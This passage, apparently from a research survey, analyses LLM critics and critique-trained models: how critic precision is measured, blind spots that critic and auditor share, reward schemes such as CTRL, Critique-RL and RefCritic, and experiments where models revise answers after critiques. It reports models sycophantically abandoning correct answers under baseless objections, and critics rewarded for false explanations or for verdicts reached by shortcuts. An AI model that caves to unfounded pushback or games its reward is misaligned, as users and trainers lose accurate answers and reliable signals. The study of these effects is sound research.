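precision = r × w / (r × w + f × (1 − w)).

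The critic is equally skilled in every row. Its precision falls because a better policy makes fewer errors for it to find and produces more correct answers that it can wrongly flag. Its F1 score also falls, from 80 in the first row to 44 in the second. To keep its precision at 80% when a tenth of the answers are wrong, it would have to flag only 2.2% of correct answers instead of 20%.

The critic's recall will probably fall as well, because the errors that remain in good answers are harder to see. In CriticEval, annotators classed 9% of the errors in low-quality answers as subtle, compared with 48% in high-quality ones. The models' critiques averaged 5.1 on low-quality answers and 4.7 on high-quality ones, on a scale of 1 to 10. If the imaginary critic caught only 60% of wrong answers in the second row, its precision would drop from 31% to 25%.

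GPT-4's critiques scored lowest on correct answers, at 6.1, compared with 7.9 on high-quality answers and 8.4 on low-quality ones. Some weaker models did not show this drop. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 5.8 on low-quality answers and 6.0 on correct ones, perhaps because a critic that tends to approve of everything does well when there is nothing to criticise.

An audit that uses only flawed answers, like that of Sun and colleagues, is therefore likely to overstate a critic's precision late in training. To get a figure that carries over, a developer should measure r and f separately and measure them again on the policy's current answers, because either may change.

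### A code reviewer in daily use

The best-documented critic in everyday use is OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which also reviews pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Unlike CriticGPT, which read a short piece of code, it can search the whole codebase and run the code and its tests. In October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

In one audit, experienced engineers rated review comments on recent changes to open-source projects for correctness and importance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), comments from GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for code review, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. Trębacz and colleagues add that ordinary GPT-5, given only the changed lines, found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Such ratings measure precision but not recall,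 because engineers who rate a comment aren't searching the code for problems the reviewer missed.

To estimate recall, the team used problems that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. This test leaves out bugs that everyone overlooked. The team acknowledges that it also gives the reviewer no credit for new, valid findings.

A developer can shift the balance with instructions alone. As Trębacz and colleagues explained in a talk, GPT-5 will produce a long list with high recall and low precision if told to report every possible issue, and a shorter, more precise one if told to report only serious bugs. OpenAI chose to give up some recall, on the grounds that programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The team wants comments that maximise this quantity:

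P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here P(correct) is the chance the comment is right, C_saved is what a correct comment saves, and the other two C terms are the time spent checking the comment and the damage from a false alarm.

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does another ten minutes' worth of damage. If p is the chance that the comment is right, its value in minutes is 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above about 21%, so the reviewer should post even quite doubtful comments. But if false alarms make programmers ignore the reviewer, each one may do more like an hour of damage, and then p has to exceed 54%. The case for precision depends mostly on this loss of trust. A nitpick that saves four minutes and takes five to check has a negative value even if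 it is certainly right. The team's example is pointing out a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

OpenAI reports that programmers change their code after 52.7% of its own reviewer's comments. This figure doesn't measure precision, because programmers can make a change without confirming that the comment is correct. They may follow a nitpick because that is quicker than arguing, or add a guard against a bug that could never occur. They often use Codex to make the change, so the same model may generate both the comment and the change. Programmers may also ignore a correct comment because the problem is old, minor or somebody else's job.

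Because of these errors, the true precision could be higher or lower than the share of comments that programmers act on. Suppose they act on 53 of 100 comments. If 10 of those were wrong and 20 of the ignored ones were right, precision would be 63%. If 15 were wrong and only 5 of the ignored ones were right, it would be 43%. Over 80% of the reactions that users leave on comments are positive, but these have a similar weakness and come only from users who chose to react. Estimating precision would require checking a random sample of comments, including the ignored ones.

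### Errors that the critic and the auditor share

Trębacz and colleagues also found that programmers made a change after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written by Codex and 53% of its comments on code written by people. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, which may not notice mistakes that it would make itself. The team regards the reviewer as similarly effective on both kinds of code, and the gap could have other causes, such as people caring less about code they didn't write. However, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and that result does not depend on whether anyone acted on a comment. Lin and colleagues saw a related effect in CriticBench, where weaker models were sometimes better at judging a stronger model's answers than the stronger model was.

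The same blind spots can affect an audit. In MetaCritique, GPT-4 writes the reference critique and judges the claims. If GPT-4 misses a flaw, the reference omits it, and a critic that also misses it loses no recall. If a critic hallucinates a flaw because of a false belief that GPT-4 shares, GPT-4 will mark the claim as true. Auto-J and UltraCM were trained on GPT-4's critiques, so their high recall may partly reflect their similarity to GPT-4.

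A critic's measured precision is higher when the auditor shares its misconceptions. Suppose a critic makes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and the auditor accepts every true claim. If the auditor's weaknesses are unrelated to the critic's and it catches 90% of false claims, it will accept 2 of them, and the measured precision will be 82%. If the auditor instead shares the misconception behind 10 of the false claims, it will accept all of those and 1 of the other 10, and the measured precision will be 91%.

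CriticEval tries to limit this problem by giving the GPT-4 judge a reference critique that people have checked. In one case, a user wanted a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and a model replied with a repetitive list of vegetables. The critique being audited said only that the recipe was not provided. GPT-4 gave this critique 8 out of 10 without a reference and 2 with one. Over the whole test, references raised the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores from 0.47 to 0.66, though people agreed with one another more closely, at 0.79.

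But GPT-4 also drafted those references, and the annotators revised only about a quarter of the text of the critiques of single answers. Lan and colleagues admit that the drafts influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks. This casts some doubt on their finding that GPT-4's critiques scored 7.8 and human ones 5.6, since GPT-4 judged the critiques against references it had drafted. When the critics instead scored the answers numerically, humans agreed with the human reference scores slightly better than GPT-4 did.

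Shared errors matter disproportionately for training, because a developer who filters critiques with a judge model will remove many of the scattered mistakes but keep those the judge also gets wrong. An audited precision of 80% doesn't distinguish a critic that makes unrelated mistakes from one that repeats the same false claim throughout the data. None of these audits included training a policy on the critiques, so they don't show how much worse the repeated claim would be.

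An auditor can avoid the shared blind spots by using evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Running a program settles many claims about code, and a known answer settles many claims about a maths problem. An auditor can also measure recall by planting bugs and counting how many the critic finds. Essays, summaries and advice often have no equivalent test, so the best available check is probably a critique that an independent human expert writes before seeing the model's draft.

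## Experiments that train the critic and shift its errors

A developer who knows a critic's errors can try to reduce them through training, and the choice of reward affects which errors become rarer. OpenAI rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that human raters ranked highly. A cheaper method replaces the raters with an answer key or a set of tests. A model revises its answer after reading the critique, and the critic receives a reward if the revision is right. Usually training updates only the critic, not the model that writes the answers and revisions.

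### Rewarding the critic for a correct revision

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic on programming problems with a method called CTRL. The critic and the answering model both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers first ran programs on their tests and had the model write critiques while seeing the results. They then trained the critic to imitate these critiques without seeing the results.

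Reinforcement learning with GRPO came next. The critic wrote several critiques of one program, and the answering model wrote a revision for each. A critique earned 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. These are the results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, as shares of all programs:

| Critic | Repairs | Harmful flips | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
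| Untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After imitation | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

Only 7.88% of the programs were correct initially. The imitation-trained critic led the answering model to break 38% of those correct programs. After reinforcement learning, the critic led it to break 11% of them.

Imitation raised the F1 score of the critic's verdicts, averaged over passing and failing programs, from 61 to 69, but it also increased harmful flips by two-thirds. One plausible reason is that the writer of the imitated critiques had seen the test failures they described. A critic that can't see the tests may learn to invent failures and report them just as confidently. Reinforcement learning then cut harmful flips by nearly three-quarters but hardly changed F1, which suggests that it mainly changed the critic's advice rather than its verdicts.

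The gains varied from one benchmark to another. On MBPP+, a set of basic problems where 78% of first attempts were right, the trained critic caused fewer flips than the untrained one (1.43% of programs versus 3.49%) but also fewer repairs (2.43% versus 3.49%). On LiveCodeBench, with GPT-4o writing and revising the programs, 33.4% were right after the trained critic's comments and 35.4% after the untrained critic's.

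### Cautious and aggressive critics

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, examined why rewarding revisions often produces a disappointing critic. Their preliminary experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in both roles. They compared three rewards, which depend only on whether the original answer and the revision are right:

| Original answer → revision | Revision reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
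|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right (repair) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong (harmful flip) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The revision reward is the one used in CTRL. The improvement reward is the revision's score minus the original answer's score. Training with either reward made harmful flips rarer but did not increase repairs much. Xi and colleagues call the resulting critics conservative because they encourage the answering model to keep its answer. The correction reward produced an aggressive critic, which increased repairs but did not reduce harmful flips effectively.

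It makes sense that the first two rewards had similar effects. They differ only by the score of the original answer, which the critic can't influence, so they rank critiques of the same answer in the same order. The correction reward changes the trade-off, because breaking a right answer now lowers the reward by 0.2 instead of 1, while repairing a wrong one still raises it by 1.

For example, suppose a critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and the answering model gets 66% of the questions right, as it did on GSM8K. Suppose also that after an objection the model repairs 30% of its wrong answers and breaks 50% of its right ones (both invented figures). Under the revision reward, approving everything earns the critic 0.66 on average and objecting to everything earns 0.66 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.3 = 0.43, so it should approve. Under the correction reward, approving everything earns 0.66 ×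 0.2 = 0.13 and objecting to everything earns 0.33 × 0.2 + 0.10 = 0.17, so it should object.

A critic can adopt either habit without getting better at judging answers. Xi and colleagues tracked the critic's accuracy separately on answers that were originally right and originally wrong. With all three rewards, accuracy improved on one group and declined on the other. The paper plots these accuracies without stating their values, but it reports overall accuracy for its main experiments. On GSM8K, a critic trained only by imitation gave the right verdict on 76.3% of answers. Critics trained with CTRL and with Retroformer, an older method that also rewards revisions, reached 76.7% and 77.6%.

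Part of the problem may be that the reward depends on how well the answering model can use the critic's advice. If the answering model corrects only three in ten wrong answers after a sound objection, the critic gets no reward for the other seven objections, and it would usually have got none for approving those answers either.

### Adding a reward for the verdict

The remedy in Critique-RL is to reward correct verdicts directly. In Stage I, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever happens to the revision. Stage II brings the revision back:

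reward = revision reward + β₁ × verdict reward − β₂ × drift from the Stage I critic

Drift here is the KL divergence, which measures how far the critic's probabilities have moved. Stage I has a similar penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained critic. β₁ is 0.2 in the paper's main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so it isn't clear how heavily the verdict counted in the main results.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These results are for Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of maths problems, MATH and AQuA:

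| Training after imitation | MATH: revisions right | MATH: verdicts right | AQuA: revisions right | AQuA: verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| Stage I only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Stage II only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Both, but no verdict reward or drift penalty in Stage II | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Both | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

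On MATH, Stage I improved verdicts by 12 points but revisions by less than 2. A verdict can correctly mark an answer wrong without giving the answering model a way to fix it. In one of the paper's examples, the critic detects the error after Stage I but gives poor advice, and the revision is also wrong. On AQuA, rewarding only the revision in Stage II lowered verdict accuracy from 68.2% to 61.6%, about where it had been before Stage I. AQuA's test set has only 254 questions, so differences of a point or two in its half of the table mean little.

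Xi and colleagues also tried the method on news summaries, which have no answer key, by treating a reward model's score as the correct one. The average gap between the critic's score and the reward model's fell from 2.77 to 0.98 on a ten-point scale. The critic thus learned to match the reward model's scores, which would include any mistaken ones.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, adopted a similar combination after imitation gave disappointing results. They trained a critic on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts and tested it on AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition. Its verdict accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 51.8% when the answering model reviewed itself, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The answering model got 14.4% of these problems right, so if the test answers had the same success rate, a critic that called every answer wrong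 would have scored 85.6%, higher than the trained critic.

Their reward for reinforcement learning is

reward = V + λ × S

V is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. S is the share of eight revisions that are right, and it counts only when the critic correctly judged the original answer wrong. This gives the critic a mild incentive to object. If λ is 1 and half the revisions succeed after a correct objection, that objection earns 1.5, while a correct approval earns 1. The critic then maximizes its expected reward by objecting whenever its estimated chance of an error is above 40%.

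Because sampling revisions is expensive, Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps with λ = 0, which rewards only the verdict, and then 300 steps with λ = 1. They compared this with a critic that had λ = 0 in both phases. The table shows the share of answers that were right after one round of critique, with Qwen2.5-14B answering:

| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
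| Imitation only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| λ = 0, first phase only | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| λ = 0 in both phases | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| λ = 0, then λ = 1 | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the verdict reward. On AIME 2025, it accounted for 4.6 of the 6.2 points gained after imitation, and the revision reward added the other 1.6. With a stronger reasoning model in both roles, the second phase raised the AIME 2025 result from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered the other two results.

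This seems to conflict with Critique-RL, where Stage I helped revisions on MATH very little. One difference is that RefCritic's answering model revises only the answers that the critic calls wrong, so when the critic approves a correct answer, the model can't change it to a wrong one. The critic's critiques also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and it may have used the extra length to check more steps.

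RefCritic also became better at locating errors, although its training data did not label the faulty steps. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the critic built on Qwen2.5-14B scored 68.0, compared with 49.7 for the model it started from. Rewarding verdicts and revisions can therefore reduce misdiagnosis, at least in maths.

### Good revisions after bad critiques

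None of these rewards depends on whether the critique's explanation is true. A critic might wrongly blame the loop in `average` for the crash on an empty list but still suggest returning 0 at the top of the function when the list is empty. That fix works, so the critic earns the full reward, and the update makes every token of the critique more likely, including the false explanation. The same happens when a critique reports the real fault along with a hallucinated one and the answering model ignores the hallucinated one.

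Xi and colleagues provide one of the few measurements of how often flawed critiques still lead to repairs. They sampled 600 critiques from the fully trained Critique-RL critic, all of which had led to a repair, and had GPT-4o grade them with access to the correct solutions. GPT-4o judged 96.2% to have the right verdict and 93.3% to be high-quality. That leaves about 23 critiques that misjudged a wrong answer and about 40 that fell short of high quality. These rates are low, but the critic had also been trained on verdicts. The audit did not include a critic rewarded only for revisions, which might do worse. It also left out right answers that stayed right, where a critique could contain a hallucinated flaw that the answering model ignored.

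Another result from the same paper suggests that some repairs depend little on the critique. The researchers tested critics on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. A reasoning model answered the problems and got 21.6% right at first. The CTRL critic's verdicts were right 21.3% of the time, about the same as if it had approved every answer, yet accuracy rose to 29.0% after revision. The researchers also tested the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason at length before answering. The verdicts on its answers were about as poor, and its accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The reasoning model may have improved just because it got a second attempt. Comparing these revisions with retries that had no critique would show how much the critique helped.

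Some researchers have begun to guard against undeserved rewards for critiques. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a filter for critiques used as training data. A critique must lead to a correct revision and pass a rubric check for relevance and usefulness, because checking the revision alone could let through vague or irrelevant critiques that did not contribute to the improvement. *ProCrit* (2026), on a critic for sarcasm detection, treats feedback that brings no visible improvement as neutral, to discourage generic comments. This rule would not catch a false explanation followed by a successful retry.

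### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic rewarded for its verdict can also be right by luck or by a shortcut. Tang and colleagues saw this often in their imitation-trained critics but did not count the cases. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gives an example in which two judgments both correctly prefer answer A to answer B. One prefers A because it finds a conversion error in B. The other calls B's mistaken conclusion, "about 5 minutes", factually correct and prefers A largely for its presentation. A reward based only on the verdict would be the same for both. Rewarding persuasion may not solve this problem either. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic is rewarded for convincing a judge model of the right verdict, so a persuasive false reason could earn as much as a true one.

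*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on verdicts alone changes a critic's reasons. The models compare two answers, list reasons, and choose the better answer. The researchers split human experts' explanations into separate points and calculated the share of these points that a model's reasons matched. This share fell from 25.1% before training to 21.1% after training with a reward for the verdict alone. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, and vague, uncheckable claims became more common.

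They then multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a correct verdict earned no reward if none of its reasons matched the experts' points. The share of expert points matched rose to 37.2%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Verdicts also improved. On JudgeBench, which tests the judging of difficult answers, the larger of two models rose from 75.7% to 82.0% correct. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

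A model can match the experts and still make false claims, however. The score for reasons is average precision, which depends on the order of the list. Suppose the experts made three points, and a model matches two of them and adds a false one. If the false claim comes last, the score is (1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. If it comes first, the score is (1/2 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.39. A hallucinated flaw at the end of the list therefore does not lower the score, and a true observation that no expert made is scored the same way as a false one.

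*DeepSeekMath-V2* penalized its proof checker more directly for false claims, multiplying the reward for an accurate proof score by the meta-verifier's rating of the checker's analysis. If a proof deserves 0.5 and the checker gives it 0.5 because of an invented gap, the accuracy reward is 1, but a rating of 0 makes the total 0. Adding the two rewards would still have given the checker credit for its correct score. The average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. But the meta-verifier produced these ratings, so some of the rise may reflect false claims that it wrongly accepts. Having experts grade the final checker's analyses, as they did to train the meta-verifier, would show how much of the improvement was real.

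Wang and colleagues also used their judges as reward models to train a policy. On creative writing prompts, the policy scored 69.1% with the judge trained on verdicts and reasons, and 62.0% with the judge trained on verdicts alone. On hard general prompts, the difference was two points, within the margin of error. The judges supplied scores, not critiques, so training them on better reasons helped the policy by making the scores more reliable.

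## Experiments that hand a model a wrong critique without training it

Most training methods that use critiques begin by having a model revise its answer. Researchers can test this step without training the model, and can choose whether the critique is right or wrong. Their results appear to conflict, since models abandon right answers after a baseless objection in some experiments but keep wrong answers through ten rounds of accurate feedback in others.

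### Counting repairs and harmful flips

Let a be a model's accuracy before it reads any critiques. Let h be the harmful-flip rate, the share of right answers that become wrong in the revision, and let r be the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that become right. Then

accuracy after revision = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

With initial accuracy a = 0.70, harmful-flip rate h = 0.10 and repair rate r = 0.20, accuracy after revision is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. The repair rate is twice the harmful-flip rate, but accuracy falls by a point because the model starts with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. Revision helps only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a), which is 2.3 at 70% accuracy and 9 at 90%. A critic that helps early in training can therefore do harm later, when the model is more accurate, even if r and h stay the same.

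*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) divides accuracy in this way for models that review their own answers, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the idea to many rounds. If h and r stay constant, accuracy approaches r/(h + r) from any starting point. In the example, the limit is 0.20/0.30, or about 67%, so a model that starts at 70% falls to 69% and then 68.3%, while one that starts at 50% rises.

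The harmful-flip rate, h, depends on both the critic's mistakes and the model's response to them. In many of the experiments below, the critic objects to every right answer, so the results reflect only the model's response. If the model makes half of the criticized right answers wrong, h is 50% in such an experiment, but it would be 10% with a critic that objects to only 20% of right answers.

Both rates also depend on which judge marks the answers. In *RAudit* (2026), two judge models marked the same 1,000 causal reasoning cases. Under GPT-4o, critiques appeared to help four of the five models on balance, but switching to the stricter GPT-5.2 could reverse the result.

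### False objections with no reasons

The simplest wrong critique claims that a correct answer is wrong and gives no details. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested how five Gemini models respond to mistaken criticism. In the paper's illustration, an agent has written code that passes all 153 tests. A user complains without naming a failing case, and the agent rewrites the code and breaks three tests. These are the harmful-flip rates on code patches, on questions from the difficult academic test Humanity's Last Exam, and on the open-ended questions of SycEval, a test of whether models give in to users:

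| Model | Code patches | Humanity's Last Exam | SycEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.4% | 70.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.6% | 66.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13.2% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.7% | 20.0% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 8.9% | 7.5% | 8.5% |

Argon, the strongest of the five, had the lowest rates, but even a rate of 8.9% is harmful when most of the work is correct. If a critic objected to every patch and 90% of the patches were correct, Argon would have to repair 80% of the faulty ones to make up for the correct ones it broke.

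To reduce harmful flips, Bui has the model write down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence before it reads the complaint. When models could consult this record, harmful flips on code patches fell to 0.23% or less for every model. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little. On Humanity's Last Exam, the method cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's harmful flips from 20.0% to 6.2%, but final accuracy was 58.8% with or without it. By the accounting above, the method must have prevented about as many repairs as harmful flips. Bui works at Google and designed the method, so an independent test would be useful.

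The wording of an objection can matter as much as its content. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports a test that used 20 correct answers per model to causal reasoning questions. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed 20% of its correct answers to wrong ones, while several other models changed none. With only 20 answers, a model with a true rate of 10% would still change none about one time in eight. A further test on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 separated the critique from a sentence telling the model that its earlier judgment was wrong. Without that sentence, the critique caused no changes from correct to wrong answers.

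In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. For 20 rounds, they told the model after every attempt that its answer was "correct", regardless of whether it was. In another run, they always told it "incorrect". For comparison, the models also worked with feedback that they wrote themselves.

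| Feedback | GPT-5 mini, AIME | o4-mini, AIME | GPT-5 mini, GPQA | o4-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 93.3% | 91.1% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Always "correct" | 90.0% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

GPT-5 mini lost little, but o4-mini lost up to 18 points. On AIME, false approval lowered o4-mini's score more than false objections did. Tu and colleagues suggest that an objection makes a model check its work again, while approval leads it to accept its first answer. On GPQA, though, false objections lowered o4-mini's score more.

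These scores are for the best of the 20 rounds, so they leave out much of the damage. If a model solves 25 problems in the first round and later changes ten of those answers to wrong ones, its best-round score is still 25. Tu and colleagues observed accuracy falling at first and then recovering. The scores therefore show that the models could do well at some point despite the false feedback, but they don't show that the feedback was harmless in a typical round.

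### Wrong diagnoses

In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) studied whether language models can play students for training teachers, and tested the effect of misdiagnosing a student's mistake. They gave each model a maths problem with a wrong answer and told it to act as the student who made the mistake. In one example, the student subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column and gets 63 for 82 − 25. They then gave the model feedback that addressed the actual mistake, addressed a different but plausible one, or only indicated that the answer was wrong.

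Here are the repair rates for four of the seven models on arithmetic problems:

| Model | Right cause | Wrong cause | No cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% |

The larger models scored only about two points lower with a wrong diagnosis than with a right one. Do and colleagues conclude that the models treated any correction as a signal to solve the problem again from their own knowledge. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made almost no difference. The models usually discussed the feedback and gave plausible reasons for changing their answers, so a revision that discusses a critique may not have depended on it.

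This result is reassuring about misdiagnosis only for problems the model can already solve. The models were assigned wrong answers instead of making their own mistakes, and most could correct them without a hint. A policy in training often gets an answer wrong because it can't solve the problem, and then it may need a correct diagnosis. Every answer in the experiment also started out wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a wrong critique turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

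Fixing a bug in a large codebase is closer to that harder case. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes a test in which a coding agent receives a plausible but false explanation of a bug partway through its work. In one case, the false explanation was that the bug came from poor handling of `memoryview`, a Python data type. The agent had already viewed code that handled this type properly, but it still repeated the explanation.

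### Hallucinated flaws in statistical models

A revision can repair a real fault while adding new ones. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) showed this with artificial data about radon, a radioactive gas, in houses. The radon level depended on the floor where it was measured and on the amount of uranium. The data also included two irrelevant columns, county and soil. The initial statistical model used only uranium, so the only thing it lacked was the floor.

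A language model wrote 20 critiques of this statistical model, and a revision system acted on each of them. The critiques often recommended generic expansions, and the revisions often added every available column, including county and soil. Many revisions therefore added spurious features along with the missing floor variable, so a simple count of repairs would include them as successes.

The method that Li and colleagues propose, called CriticAL, makes the critic support its claim with a test:

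1. The critic writes a short program that computes a number from the data, such as the difference in average radon between floors.
2. The system computes this number for the real data and for many datasets simulated from the statistical model.
3. It keeps the critique only if the real number would be very unusual among the simulated ones, after allowing for how many such tests the critic has tried.

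Five of CriticAL's 20 critiques passed the significance test, and four of those correctly identified the floor as the problem. The fifth correctly said that the model did not reproduce the range of radon values, but it gave no cause, and the revision system again added features indiscriminately. A significance test can remove hallucinated flaws, but a true critique that is too vague can still lead to the same bad revision.

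### Wrong answers from simulated peers

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared harmful and helpful influence in one experiment. A model answered a multiple-choice question, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. The peers gave their own answers instead of critiques, and a typical message was "I go with (B)", with no reasons.

In the baseline, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong answer. When all six agreed on one wrong answer, the harmful-flip rate rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six agreed on the right answer, the repair rate rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

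The comparison warrants caution for three reasons. The baseline already favours the right answer, giving it three votes and each wrong option one, so agreement on the right answer is a smaller change than agreement on a wrong one. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder. The four models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, also differed widely. When faced with unanimous peers, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% and corrected 5.0%.

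Another result makes the difficulty of the questions less of a concern. On questions they had already got wrong, the models followed a bad suggestion at least as readily as a good one. They switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time when the peers agreed on a wrong answer, and 51.5% of the time when the peers agreed on the right one.

Prompting models to think more reduced both harmful flips and repairs. Adding a reflection step lowered harmful flips from 63.9% to 41.2% when peers were unanimously wrong, but it also lowered repairs from 52.7% to 33.4% when peers were unanimously right. Qu and colleagues found that reflection mostly returned the model to its first answer. Bui's method had a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam, protecting right answers but reducing repairs.

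### Accurate critiques that models fail to use

The best-known experiment with good feedback is in *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It tested five models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, on nine sets of problems. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini saw the correct answer, along with a full solution if one existed, and wrote feedback. A filter masked the final answer in the feedback. The model being tested could try again up to ten times.

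Accuracy improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers' target was the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below this target on AIME 2024 and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA.

The content of the feedback did matter here. Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. This differs from the results of Do and colleagues, probably because AIME problems are much harder for a model to solve on a second try without help.

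OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. Depending on the problem set and the model, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to "feedback resistance", meaning the feedback was sound but the model did not use it correctly. Faulty feedback caused about 30% of the failures on the multiple-choice test MMLU Pro, even though the critic had the right answer.

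"Resistance" covers at least two problems. Some models may have been unable to follow the feedback. On a multiplication task with unfamiliar base-16 rules, no model got above 20% after ten rounds, and revising answers more readily would not supply the missing skill. On multiple-choice questions, however, models often returned to the same one or two options after feedback had ruled them out, even though avoiding an option that has just failed takes no special knowledge. When Jiang and colleagues sampled 25 new answers and discarded those the model had already tried, accuracy rose but still did not reach the target.

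*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small agents that call software tools. After a call failed, the agent's prompt contained the call and its error message. The agents then repeated the failed call word for word on 19% of items, although they had never chosen it before the failure. Most of this effect came from having the call's text in the prompt, regardless of the message that followed. A critique that quotes a faulty line could similarly lead a model to repeat that line, but the experiments did not test critiques of answers.

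Newer models still have these problems. In *Seq@K* (2026), revisions often left requests unaddressed. In one case, GPT-5.2 kept the same argument about painting in every revision and changed only the side job it recommended. Some revisions satisfied all of the feedback but broke a requirement that the earlier version had met. In *A2utoLPBench* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of optimisation problems fell from 15.09% to 13.21% when it worked with a critic. The model ignored a specific diagnosis of one problem and replaced a correct answer to another with a wrong one. The percentages correspond to 8 and 7 problems out of 53, so the decline may amount to a single problem.

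### Why models keep wrong answers and drop right ones

Part of the conflict disappears once we separate changing an answer from finding the right one. Imagine a model that reconsiders 60% of its answers after any objection, whether the objection is sound or not. On questions it first got right, a new attempt succeeds 80% of the time. On questions it first got wrong, which are harder for it, a new attempt succeeds 15% of the time. (These are invented figures.) Then

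h = 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%

r = 0.60 × 0.15 = 9%

The model responds in the same way to objections to its right answers and to its wrong ones. After feedback, 91% of the wrong answers are still wrong, and about one in eight of the right answers become wrong. If the model started with 70% accuracy, it would end with 64%. A researcher who studies only the wrong answers may call the model resistant, while one who studies only the right answers may call it too compliant.

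This simple model also explains why the experiments differ. When the problems are easy, almost every new attempt succeeds, as in the simulated-student study. Accurate details improve the chance of success on hard problems, as they did for Maverick on AIME. When the original answer is right, a false critique that proposes a specific change, such as `range(len(numbers) - 1)` for the averaging function, makes a new attempt less likely to succeed, because the language model can introduce an error just by copying the suggestion.

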